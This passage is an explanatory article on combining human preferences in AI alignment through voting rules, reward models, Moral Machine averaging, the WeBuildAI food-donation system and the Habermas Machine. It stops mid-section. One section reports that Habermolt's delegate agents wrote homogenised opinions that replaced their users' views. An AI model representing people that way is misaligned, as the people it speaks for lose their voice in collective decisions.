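# Combining learned preferences by voting in AI alignment: what the axioms guarantee and where they fail

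## Preference models, ballots and voting rules

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. It dates to the eighteenth century, when Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet disagreed about how to count votes among more than two candidates. AI alignment is the newer effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Social choice theory is relevant to alignment because people want different things from the same system. For example, a chatbot that answers political questions with an opinion will please some users and annoy others, and a company that trains it on human judgments has to combine conflicting judgments into one way of behaving.

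Unlike in an ordinary election, most of the ballots in this setting are predicted. Developers cannot ask every user to rank every possible answer to every possible question, so they collect a limited number of judgments, fit a statistical model that predicts the rest, and combine the predictions. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the predictions have to extend to responses nobody has judged, prompts nobody has tried, and people who never took part.

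### From comparisons to a preference model

The raw material is usually a pair. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. To get from a pile of such picks to a general prediction, developers mostly rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give every alternative (every option under comparison, such as a response) a number r, its reward. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a person chooses a over b with probability

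1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

The chance of picking a over b depends only on the reward of a minus the reward of b, so adding ten points to every reward doesn't change it. Equal rewards give a 50% chance. A lead of 1 for a gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. We can also use the formula to calculate the gap from people's choices. If they pick a over b 75% of the time, the gap is ln(0.75/0.25), about 1.1.

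Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is called maximum likelihood estimation. In practice, this is done by minimising a penalty, ln(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))), summed over all comparisons. The penalty for a comparison is 0.13 if the chosen response's reward is 2 higher than the rejected one's, and 2.13 if it is 2 lower. Fitting adjusts the rewards to reduce the larger penalty.

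So far each alternative has its own separate reward, which leaves no way to score a response that nobody has compared. Developers therefore compute the reward from features. Suppose a response has two features, an accuracy grade and a length in paragraphs, and one person's parameter vector is θ = (2, −1), which adds two points per grade and subtracts one per paragraph. A response with grade 3 and five paragraphs gets 6 − 5 = 1, and a response with grade 2 and two paragraphs gets 4 − 2 = 2. The model predicts that this person will choose the shorter, less accurate response 73% of the time, even if neither response appeared in the data. For language models, a neural network supplies thousands of features, few of which have a name.

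The best-known application of these ideas is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons of responses and fit a reward model, a function that gives every response a single score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. The result is a policy, a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, and λ denotes how hard training pushes that policy towards high reward. RLHF is now part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but according to Lambert, most preference tuning still uses Bradley–Terry models.

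### One model per person, or one model for everybody

A developer with comparisons from many people can combine them in two ways. The first is to fit a preference model for each person, with a separate θ learned from that person's choices alone. When a decision comes up, each model ranks the available alternatives, and a voting rule combines those rankings into a collective one. The vote is explicit, so somebody has to choose the rule, and anybody can inspect that choice.

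Standard RLHF takes the second approach, pooling all comparisons into a single dataset and fitting one reward model to them. If 60 annotators prefer one response and 40 prefer the other, the fitting procedure resolves the conflict, so it acts as an aggregation rule even though no step is called a vote. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) criticize this aggregation as opaque, because RLHF methods assume one true reward function behind everyone's answers.

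The idea of an explicit vote among models is about a decade old. In *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) connected machine ethics with voting theory and asked whether a system could treat ethical principles as the preferences of one more "dummy" voter. They wanted to replace plain preference aggregation with a procedure that would keep preferences from overriding ethical principles, and did not propose that models of people should vote. Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) made that proposal in a parenthesis in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, suggesting "letting our models of multiple people's moral values vote over the relevant alternatives". Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) took up that phrase in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* and built a working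 system for the dilemmas of self-driving cars.

### A hundred people and three answers

To compare voting rules, most of what follows uses one small example. A user asks a chatbot a divisive political question, and there are three candidate responses. Response A takes a side, B lays out the arguments on both sides, and C declines to answer. Of 100 people, 51 rank them A≻B≻C (the sign ≻ means "preferred to") and 49 rank them B≻C≻A. A complete record of everyone's rankings is called a preference profile.

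Plurality, also known as first past the post, counts first places only. Response A has 51, B has 49 and C has none.

Copeland's rule scores each alternative by how many others it beats head-to-head. For example, if A beats both B and C by 51 to 49, and B beats C by 100 to 0, then A scores two, B scores one and C scores zero. An alternative that beats every other, as A does here, is called a Condorcet winner.

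The Borda count gives an alternative one point each time a voter ranks another alternative below it, and adds up the points across voters. With three alternatives, a first place is worth 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. Response A gets 51 × 2 = 102 points. Response B gets 51 × 1 from the first group and 49 × 2 from the second, for a total of 149, and C gets 49.

| Rule | A | B | C | Collective ranking |
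|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 51 | 49 | 0 | A≻B≻C |
| Copeland | 2 | 1 | 0 | A≻B≻C |
| Borda | 102 | 149 | 49 | B≻A≻C |

There are decent arguments for both winners. A majority prefers A to either alternative, but 49 people rank A last, while nobody ranks B below second. Voting rules can disagree even more than this. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues give a profile of 23 voters on which three well-known rules produce three different winners.

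The choice also matters in practice for RLHF. Under idealised conditions, a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda counts, as a later section proves. But many developers first replace the conflicting labels on each pair with the majority label, and Halpern and colleagues note that this changes the implicit rule to Copeland's. In the example, this step would move the top score from the balanced answer to the partisan one, even though it looks like data cleaning.

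### Error or disagreement

Whether that cleaning is sensible depends on whether the 49 dissenting labels are errors or real differences in preference. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) distinguishes two views of voting. In the first, some alternatives really are better than others, and voting is meant to estimate which ones from votes that are noisy readings of the truth. In the second, preferences are simply the voters' own, and voting is meant to find an acceptable compromise.

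Condorcet's jury theorem supports the estimating view. Suppose exactly one of two options is correct, and each voter independently has a better than even chance of picking it. Then the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. For example, if three voters are each right two times in three, their majority is right 20 times in 27, or 74% of the time.

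With three alternatives, the answer starts to depend on what kind of mistakes people make. Condorcet assumed that a voter judges each pair correctly with the same probability, above one half. The most likely true ranking is then the one that agrees with the most individual pairwise judgments. The 100 people make 300 such judgments. A≻B≻C agrees with 202 of them and B≻A≻C with 200, so the estimate is A≻B≻C. Suppose instead that voters place the best alternative first, second or last with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Conitzer and Sandholm show that the likelihood of each candidate answer is then proportional to 2 raised to its Borda count. The estimate becomes B, with 2^149 against 2^102 for A. Their construction works for any rule that awards points by position. So even if there is a shared truth, the choice of voting rule depends on how people make mistakes.

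Neither error model fits the example very well. All 100 people agree that B is better than C, yet the same 49 would have to be mistaken about both A against B and A against C. Independent errors at a common rate do not cluster this way. Two groups with different ideas of what a chatbot is for would produce this profile.

Pooled comparisons can't always distinguish a divided population from random answers. If 50 people rank A≻B≻C and 50 rank C≻B≻A, every pair splits 50–50, which is also the split expected if all 100 had tossed coins. A single reward model fitted to the pairs gives the three responses equal scores in both cases. Researchers differ on how to interpret conflicting labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) treats label noise as something to correct, and reports estimated noise rates in public preference datasets that range from minor to nearly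 50%. A rate near 50% could come from careless annotators or an evenly divided population, and a method that assumes carelessness will erase a real division. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews work on language annotation in which disagreement reflects ambiguous wording or plural values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) emphasizes another possibility, that some annotators have no settled preference and answer only because the task requires it, which no voting rule can fix.

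The estimating view surely fits some questions and not others. It is the natural view for questions of fact, and Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues relied on it when they hoped that individuals' idiosyncratic moral mistakes would cancel out when judgments were aggregated. But they also allowed, in the same paper, that a moral AI system need not dictate one true answer where people weigh the considerations differently. For such cases, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, recommend giving up on estimation and judging an aggregation method by the axioms it satisfies.

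### What an axiom is

In voting theory, an axiom is a precisely stated property that a voting rule should have on every possible profile, so a single counterexample, however unlikely, shows that a rule violates it. Despite the name, no axiom is unquestionable, according to Grossi (2021) in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*; each captures something that people may want from a collective decision, at least in some contexts.

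Three basic axioms concern equal treatment of voters, equal treatment of alternatives, and sensible response to support. A rule is *anonymous* if the outcome stays the same when voters swap ballots. In the example, it must not matter which 51 people favour A, so a rule that counts an expert's ballot twice is not anonymous. A rule is *neutral* if renaming the alternatives on every ballot changes the outcome only by renaming them there too. A rule that keeps "decline to answer" as the default unless two thirds of voters want something different is not neutral, though a developer may have good reasons to use it. A rule is *monotonic* if a winning alternative still wins after a voter moves it up and leaves the order of the others unchanged. Grossi's example of a rule that is not monotonic is one that chooses an alternative whenever an odd number of voters support it. Under this rule, A would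 be among the winners with 51 supporters but not with 52.

Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for two alternatives and an odd number of voters, simple majority is the only rule that has all three of these properties and always names a single winner. With three or more alternatives, the properties do little to narrow the choice of rule, because plurality, Copeland and Borda all have them.

*Pareto optimality*, or unanimity, requires the collective ranking to put a above b whenever every voter prefers a to b. All 100 people prefer the balanced answer (B) to the refusal (C), so B must rank above C, and it does under all three rules. The Borda count satisfies the axiom because every voter gives more points to a than to b, so a has the larger total. Ge and colleagues describe the axiom as a basic requirement that every standard voting method satisfies in the classical setting, but the guarantee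 can fail for reward models trained on features.

*Pairwise majority consistency* is more demanding. It requires the rule to output the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, whenever such a ranking exists. In the example, majorities put A above B, A above C and B above C, so the rule must output A≻B≻C. The Borda count returns B≻A≻C and therefore violates the axiom. Plurality returns the required ranking here but can fail on other profiles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives a profile of 21 voters in which A, B and C receive 8, 7 and 6 first places, while majorities of 13 to 8 prefer C to B, C to A and B to A. Plurality reverses the majority ranking in this case. Copeland's rule always satisfies the axiom, because in a ranking that agrees with every majority the top alternative beats all the others, the next beats all but one, and so on.

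A defender of Borda can reply that the axiom does not take into account that A is the worst outcome for 49 people, and that a two-vote margin is a weak reason to impose it on them. Philosophers and voting theorists still disagree about this. Arrow's theorem, discussed in a later section, shows that no method of ranking three or more alternatives can have every attractive property, so demanding them all does not settle the dispute.

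## Averaging everyone's model before the vote

Noothigattu and colleagues designed their system for a car that has lost its brakes and can only choose whom to hit. The car must decide in a split second, which is too short to run models of a million people, so they averaged the models in advance into a single summary model that the car uses instead. Averaging also makes the choice of voting rule almost irrelevant, which they consider a strength of the system.

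### From a million models to one

The comparisons came from Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors 13 dilemmas per session. In each dilemma the visitor picks the better of two outcomes, such as killing three passengers or killing two pedestrians. The system describes an outcome by 23 numbers: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, the number of each of 20 character types (pregnant woman, male athlete, dog and so on), and the total number of victims. The dataset holds 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. A later section covers the dispute over whether such answers are good moral evidence.

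The next step fits a model to each person. Noothigattu and colleagues used the Thurstone–Mosteller model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry. It assumes that a person's utility for an option x fluctuates around a mean of θ·x (each feature times its weight, added up), following a normal distribution with variance 1/2. The person picks whichever option has the higher utility at that moment. The gap between two such utilities has variance 1, so the person chooses a over b with probability

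Φ(θ·(a − b))

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t. A lead of 0 gives 50%, a lead of 1 gives 84% and a lead of 2 gives 97.7%.

The third step averages all 1.3 million parameter vectors into one, θ̄. The car would multiply θ̄ by the features of each available outcome and choose the outcome with the highest total. It would do this only if every technical way of avoiding the accident had failed and the law had not settled the matter.

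Ideally, Noothigattu and colleagues wanted the summary to reproduce the mean profile, which gives every voter's predicted rankings equal weight. But Thurstone–Mosteller rankings have no explicit formula, and there was no straightforward way to find the best θ, so they matched utilities instead. Averaging all N voters' fluctuating utilities for an option x gives a normal variable with mean θ̄·x, and they proved that the model with parameter θ̄ comes closest to it in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. However, averaging utilities can hide disagreement. If one person loves an option and another hates it, their average utility is middling, whereas the mean profile still contains two opposed rankings.

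### Why the voting rule stops mattering

The summary model assigns a probability to each ranking, and we can treat those probabilities as the vote shares of an imaginary electorate. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that we then don't need to choose between Borda, Copeland and other voting rules. Their proof uses a relation they call swap-dominance. Option a *swap-dominates* option b if every ranking that places a above b has at least as many voters as the same ranking with a and b exchanged.

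An example is easiest to compute with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings. It fills first place, then second place from the remaining alternatives, and so on, choosing each alternative with probability proportional to its e^r. Suppose e^r is 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. An electorate of 105 then divides as follows.

| A above B | Voters | A and B exchanged | Voters |
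|---|---|---|---|
| A≻B≻C | 40 | B≻A≻C | 24 |
| A≻C≻B | 20 | B≻C≻A | 6 |
| C≻A≻B | 10 | C≻B≻A | 5 |

The left-hand number is larger in every row, so A swap-dominates B. The same check shows that A and B both swap-dominate C. Plurality, Copeland and Borda all return A≻B≻C here.

The theorem is that this agreement always holds. If the electorate follows a single Thurstone–Mosteller or Plackett–Luce model, the option with the highest mean utility is among the winners under every anonymous, neutral and monotonic rule. (Monotonicity here includes one further condition, that moving a winner up never turns a loser into a winner.)

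For contradiction, we suppose that some such rule elects B and not A in the electorate above. There are 16 more voters with A≻B≻C than with B≻A≻C, and the other two rows have surpluses of 14 and 5. On all of these surplus ballots, we first move B up to just below A if it is not there already. Raising B, a winner, cannot make B lose or A win. On the same ballots, we then move A down to B's old place. Lowering A, a loser, cannot make it win, so A still loses. The electorate is now the original one with the names A and B exchanged, and since B won originally, a neutral rule has to elect A, which contradicts A's loss.

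It remains to show that a higher mean utility implies swap-dominance. Under the Thurstone–Mosteller model, for any two different utility levels, the probability density for A having the higher level and B the lower one is e^(2 × gap in levels × gap in means) times the density for the reverse. If A has the higher mean, this factor is at least 1, so every ranking with A above B is at least as likely as the same ranking with A and B swapped.

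A second theorem concerns what happens when options are removed. A rule is *stable* if the original winners that remain, if any, are exactly the winners from the smaller set. The Borda count does not guarantee this. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example in which half the voters rank x≻u≻v≻y≻w and the other half rank y≻w≻x≻u≻v. With one voter of each kind, x beats y by 6 points to 5. If u and v are removed, y beats x by 3 to 2, although no voter's ranking of the remaining options has changed. A car that used such a rule could reverse its choice between two outcomes because other outcomes had become impossible. But if a single Thurstone–Mosteller or Plackett–Luce model generates the votes, the Borda and Copeland winners are exactly the options with the highest mean utility. Removing other options does not change those means, so both rules are stable.

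### What the accuracy figures measure

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the averaging step by using the same 1.3 million fitted models to choose winners in two ways. The first method used the averaged model, θ̄. The second sampled an election by repeatedly drawing a random voter and a ranking from that voter's model, then applying the Borda count. Across 3,000 test dilemmas, the two methods chose the same winner 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% of the time with ten. Random guessing would match 50% and 10% of the time, so the averaged model closely approximates an election among these fitted models.

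The figures do not show whether the fitted models resemble the people. Both methods pick a winner using the same estimates, so if the estimates are wrong, the methods can agree on the wrong answer. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check the learning step on this data, because nobody knows what 1.3 million people would collectively choose from a given set of options. The percentages also weight all dilemmas equally, and the mismatches may well be concentrated in the ones that divide people most.

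They did check the learning step on artificial voters, whose true preferences they knew. The table shows how often the fitted models produced the same winner as the true ones.

| Artificial electorate | 30 comparisons per voter | 100 comparisons per voter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 voters, 10 features, 5 options | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| Same, with 40 voters | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| Same as first row, with 3 options | 88.8% | 93.5% |
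| Same as first row, with 20 features | 74.6% | 88.2% |

The real voters gave about 14 answers each, and their models had 23 features, so those models were harder to estimate than any in the table. But there were far more voters, and the second row suggests that individual errors partly cancel in a larger electorate. Noothigattu and colleagues rely on this cancellation, which works for errors in random directions but not for errors that most voters share.

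With so few answers, the likelihood may have no maximum. If a person's 14 comparisons are linearly independent, some θ with 23 weights reproduces every answer, and doubling that θ makes the answers more probable still. The length of the fitted θ then depends on where the computer stops searching or on a penalty that the developer adds. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) studies this problem for logistic regression, the statistical form of Bradley–Terry, and notes that the same condition applies to the normal-distribution version.

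Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, tested predictions of individual answers. They fitted models to samples from 10,000 Moral Machine respondents, using each person's first eight answers to predict the remaining five. When they fitted a separate model to each person, adding respondents did not improve accuracy, because one person's answers contributed nothing to another's model. Adding respondents did improve accuracy in a hierarchical model, which assumes that individual weights scatter around a group average. Noothigattu and colleagues recommend such a model, but it pulls people with few recorded answers towards the group, so it can make unusual views look milder than they are. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a related approach for language models, in which all annotators share a small set of learned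 reward functions and each annotator has their own linear weights over them.

The high agreement in the Moral Machine test may also reflect how similar the voters' models were. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of combining 137 parameter vectors learned from Moral Machine data. The average angle between two vectors was 21 degrees, so two voters would agree on about 88% of pairs if the features varied evenly in all directions. All five methods gave almost the same results. When the comparison kept only the two features on which the vectors differed most, the average angle rose to 80 degrees and the methods gave different results. Each vector probably represents a country, since *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses the data in that form. If so, disagreement within each country had already been lost before the comparison.

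### Where the disagreement goes

The theorem about voting rules applies to the imaginary electorate that the summary model generates. The real population is a mixture of 1.3 million different models, and it may not resemble any single Thurstone–Mosteller model.

Suppose option a has 1 more unit of a single feature than option b and they are otherwise the same, and that 60 voters have θ = +2 and 40 have θ = −4. The average is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, so under the summary model only Φ(−0.4), or 34%, of the imaginary electorate prefers a, and every anonymous, neutral and monotonic rule would choose b. Among the actual voters, each of the 60 is predicted to pick a with probability 97.7% and the 40 almost never do, so a gets 0.6 × 97.7%, or about 59%, of the vote and would win under majority rule. The mean profile, which Noothigattu and colleagues had wanted to reproduce, also favours a.

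The length of θ doesn't show that the 40 care twice as much, because choices reveal utility only relative to the amount of noise in them. If it did, a defender of averaging could reasonably argue that a good decision should take this into account. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, makes the point about noise for logit models, where analysts usually fix its scale by convention and estimate everything else against it. Here the convention is a variance of 1/2 for everybody. A voter with θ = −4 might have stronger feelings than one with θ = −2, or might have the same feelings and answer more consistently.

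Fourteen answers are barely enough to distinguish these voters anyway. If each comparison involves a feature difference of 1, a voter with θ = 2 answers all 14 the same way 72% of the time, and a voter with θ = 4 does so 99.96% of the time. Yet the outcome in the example depends on this value that the data hardly constrain, since the 40 win if their θ is below −3 and lose if it is above. Rescaling every θ to the same length would remove this problem, but Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, found that averaging vectors of equal length still gives a minority less than its proportional share of disputed decisions.

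In the previous section's chatbot example, 51 people ranked A≻B≻C and 49 ranked B≻C≻A, and Copeland and Borda gave different winners. Neither A nor B swap-dominates the other in that profile, so no single Thurstone–Mosteller model could have produced it. Suppose the 51 have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, and the 49 have 0, 2 and 1. The averages are 1.02, 1.49 and 0.49, which are the Borda counts divided by 100, and B wins. If we double the utilities of the 51, nobody's ranking changes, but A now wins by 2.04 to 2.00. In both cases, plurality, Copeland and Borda would all give the same winner as the averages if we applied them to the summary model. The rules give the same answer because averaging has already determined the winner, which depends on how the utilities were scaled.

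Averaging also hides majority cycles. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives the standard case of three raters who rank a≻b≻c, b≻c≻a and c≻a≻b. If each rater has utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for their first, second and third choices, the raters' Thurstone–Mosteller models together predict a 57% majority for a over b, another for b over c, and another for c over a. Each option's average utility is 1, so the summary model predicts a 50–50 split on every pair. No parameters would make it predict a cycle, because it prefers one option to another exactly when the mean utility is higher, and ordering by mean utility is always transitive. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) classes both Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models as fully transitive for this reason.

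*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) extends the agreement result to a wider class of rules by replacing swap-dominance with two weaker relations. Option a dominates b under *pairwise majority dominance* if at least as many voters prefer a to b as prefer b to a. It dominates b under *position dominance* if, for every k, at least as many voters rank a in their top k places as rank b there. If majority dominance produces an ordering without cycles, then the Black, Dodgson, Young, Kemeny, Nanson and Minimax rules all choose the options that no other option beats. If position dominance produces a complete ordering, then every scoring rule that gives fewer points to each lower place chooses the option at the top.

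The two orderings can conflict even without a cycle. In one of their examples, with 11 voters, 4 rank a≻b≻c, 2 rank b≻a≻c, 3 rank b≻c≻a and 2 rank c≻a≻b. Majorities prefer a to both b and c, while position dominance puts b first. The conflict disappears when utilities are independent draws from a common family, such as normal distributions that differ only in their means. Fioravanti and colleagues conclude that a designer can then justify a decision by citing the good properties of all the rules that would have produced it. That justification is weaker for an averaged model, because the rules agree about an electorate that the designer constructed, and their properties do not show that the construction treated the real voters fairly.

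Noothigattu and colleagues suggest keeping more of the disagreement by summarising the population as a mixture of a few models instead of one. Two models would represent the 60 and the 40 in the example exactly. But their theorems would no longer apply, and different voting rules could again pick different winners. They also left open how to aggregate the mixture quickly enough for a car.

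## Holding an election among individual models

Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the voters' models to save time. An organisation with a few dozen voters and several seconds for each decision can instead keep each person's model and hold a new election every time. The choice of voting rule then matters again, because the individual models can disagree in any pattern.

### Voting on food donations

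412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, matches surplus food from shops and caterers with shelters, food pantries and similar organisations, and volunteers deliver it. Its dispatchers chose each recipient by hand, sometimes for more than 100 donations a day. They often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year spent with the nonprofit building a system in which models of its stakeholders vote on where each donation should go.

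The 23 voters were three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. Everyone except the staff had answered an email, and all but one participant were white. The people who eat the food did not take part, so employees of the recipient organisations spoke for them.

Each voter answered 40 to 50 comparisons between two hypothetical recipients, described by factors such as travel time, the local poverty rate and the weeks since the last donation. Lee and colleagues fitted a separate Thurstone–Mosteller model to each voter's answers. Voters could also write their own scoring rule, for example by giving more points for higher poverty. Lee and colleagues then tested how well the model and the rule predicted the voter's answers to 50 new comparisons. Across the 14 voters with complete results, the learned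 models were right 83% of the time on average, with a range of 56% to 94%, and the handwritten rules were right 78% of the time.

Fifteen participants then chose which version would vote on their behalf, and ten picked the learned model. One man preferred his own rule, which had predicted 76% of his answers, to a learned model that had predicted 90%. He did not trust his case-by-case answers and thought policy should come from principles. For someone like him, a model's accuracy on new comparisons may be a poor measure of how well it represents him.

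When a donation comes in, every model ranks all the eligible recipients, the Borda count combines the rankings, and a human dispatcher chooses from the top twelve. Each group's share of the vote is the average of what participants proposed: 46% for staff, 24% for recipient organisations, 19% for volunteers and 11% for donors. This gives each staff member about 15 votes out of 100 and each donor fewer than two. These unequal weights violate anonymity, but all participants except one thought that influence should depend on a person's role.

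Lee and colleagues tested the system on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with those of the dispatchers.

| | Dispatchers | Election among models |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of donations (Gini index, 0 = equal) | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the least-served half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance driven | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

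This was a simulation in which no recipient could turn down a donation. It also doesn't show that voting produced the improvement, because the comparison included neither another voting rule nor a single participant's model. All four groups gave distance a high weight and favoured needier recipients, so one person's model might have done about as well.

### The Habermas Machine

The food system chooses from a list of existing organisations. In the Habermas Machine, a language model writes the alternatives as well. Its developers at Google DeepMind named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and its job is to write a statement on a political question that a divided group can endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the procedure:

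1. About five people each write a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts 16 candidate group statements.
3. A personalised reward model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts.
4. The Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later essay by members of the same team, calls this a "simulated election". In the experiments, the system repeated it to produce several winners, which the participants then ranked themselves. A second Schulze election, with real ballots this time, chose the group's statement. Participants wrote critiques of it, and the whole process ran again to produce a revised version. Predicted ballots thus decided which drafts people saw, and people decided among those. (Picking the best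 of 16 drafts favours any whose support the reward model overestimates, a problem for a later section.)

The reward model is a single Bradley–Terry network that takes a participant's written opinion as input. It was trained on the rankings of earlier participants, so it can predict the ballot of someone who has never ranked anything. The food system needed dozens of answers from each voter before it could predict that voter's ballot.

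In the best-known test, 75 groups of up to six people compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The mediators were randomly chosen participants, not professionals, who received training and were promised a bonus for winning statements. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but its lead in endorsement remained after correcting for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority view. This comparison left out the critique stage, which seems to help. Three other groups of participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time.

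The total of 5,734 participants covers all the experiments, and only 439 of them took part in the comparison with human mediators. Most participants came from a crowdsourcing website, although *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes the whole sample as representative of the UK. Only the 200 members of a virtual citizens' assembly were a demographically representative sample, and their results were similar.

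Agreement within groups also rose. The gap between the shares of members on each side of a question grew by about eight percentage points after a session, but did not change in groups that only read each other's opinions. Human mediators may have the same effect, since Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in an exploratory analysis of rounds that the human mediator had won.

### How the Schulze method works

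Suppose nine people rank three drafts. Four rank a≻b≻c, three rank b≻c≻a and two rank c≻a≻b. Then b beats c 7 to 2, a beats b 6 to 3, and c beats a 5 to 4. Every draft loses to another, so there is no Condorcet winner.

The Schulze method ranks candidates by comparing chains of majority victories. A chain is as strong as its weakest link, measured by the number of people on the winning side. The direct link from c to a has strength 5. The chain from a to c runs through b, with links of 6 and 7, so its strength is 6. Since 6 is more than 5, a ranks above c despite losing to it head-to-head. The same comparison puts a above b (6 against 5) and b above c (7 against 5), so a wins, and the only majority the ranking contradicts is the narrowest, c's over a. If there is a Condorcet winner, nothing beats it, so no chain leads to it and the Schulze method elects it.

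Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule with *independence of clones*, meaning that adding near-copies of an alternative does not change whether it or a rival wins. A language model asked for 16 drafts will produce near-copies, and the Borda count is vulnerable to them. In the chatbot example, with 51 ballots of A≻B≻C and 49 of B≻C≻A, the balanced answer B wins under Borda. Now add A′, a paraphrase of the partisan answer A that everybody ranks just below the original. With four alternatives, the places are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, so A gets 51 × 3 + 49 × 1 = 202 and B gets 51 × 1 + 49 × 3 = 198. The paraphrase makes A the winner, even though no voter has changed their ranking of A, B and C. Under the Schulze method, A wins with or without the paraphrase.

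### Representatives for absent voters

Participants in the Habermas Machine still had to write, rank and criticise. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, later fine-tuned language models to stand in for participants in the same kind of consensus-finding. They argue that a model represents a person well if the procedure's outcomes have the same expected value to the participants when the model takes that person's place, even if it doesn't copy the person's every word. Whether a model is good enough therefore depends on the procedures it will take part in, including the voting rule.

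Habermolt is a public website where people delegate debating and voting to AI agents. Each agent interviews its user, stores what it learns, and later joins debates without the user present. There it writes an opinion, may draft a statement, and ranks everyone's drafts. The platform uses the Schulze method to choose the winner. When somebody adds a new draft, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents reconsider, so part of a ballot may be a placeholder.

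Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, found signs that the agents' own habits replace their users' views. Opinions that agents wrote unprompted scored 0.745 for textual similarity to each other, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic, though there were only 33 of the latter. In one debate, 36 of 54 unprompted opinions began with the same phrase. Longer user profiles did not make the opinions more distinctive. Users can correct their agents, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through the site's own agents revised one.

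The same experiment compared Schulze with a Bradley–Terry tally of the same rankings, over ten debates. Two language models, rather than the users, judged whether each winner represented the agents better than a baseline statement did. Schulze won 62% of these comparisons according to one judge and 93% according to the other, while the tally won 57% and 88%. The win rates differed by 31 percentage points between judges, but by only 5 between rules.

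*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it, because Habermas did not think that discussion should aim at consensus. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* cites a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if an AI system facilitated it, although the study did not show them what such a system produces.

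### What an axiom guarantees about predicted ballots

If the ballots are predictions of people's preferences, a voting rule that satisfies pairwise majority consistency is guaranteed to agree with the majorities among the predictions, but these may differ from the majorities among the people.

Prediction errors can easily break unanimity. All 100 people in the chatbot example prefer B to the refusal, C. If each model has an independent 90% chance of predicting this preference correctly, all 100 will do so in about one election in 38,000. In the rest, at least one ballot doesn't rank B above C, so Pareto optimality no longer requires the voting rule to do so. Standard rules would still put B above C here, because about 90 of the 100 ballots do.

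Which rules tolerate such errors? Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, studied this question for the food system. They assume that each voter has a true ranking and that the predicted one is a noisy copy drawn from the Mallows model. In this model, the probability of a predicted ranking is proportional to

φ^(number of pairs in the wrong order)

where φ is between 0 and 1, and a smaller φ means better predictions. Two alternatives that are next to each other in the true ranking keep their order with probability 1/(1 + φ). For an accuracy of 90%, φ is 1/9. Alternatives that are further apart are harder to reverse. With φ = 1/9 and three alternatives, the first and last keep their order 97.9% of the time.

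We can now run the chatbot election on predicted ballots.

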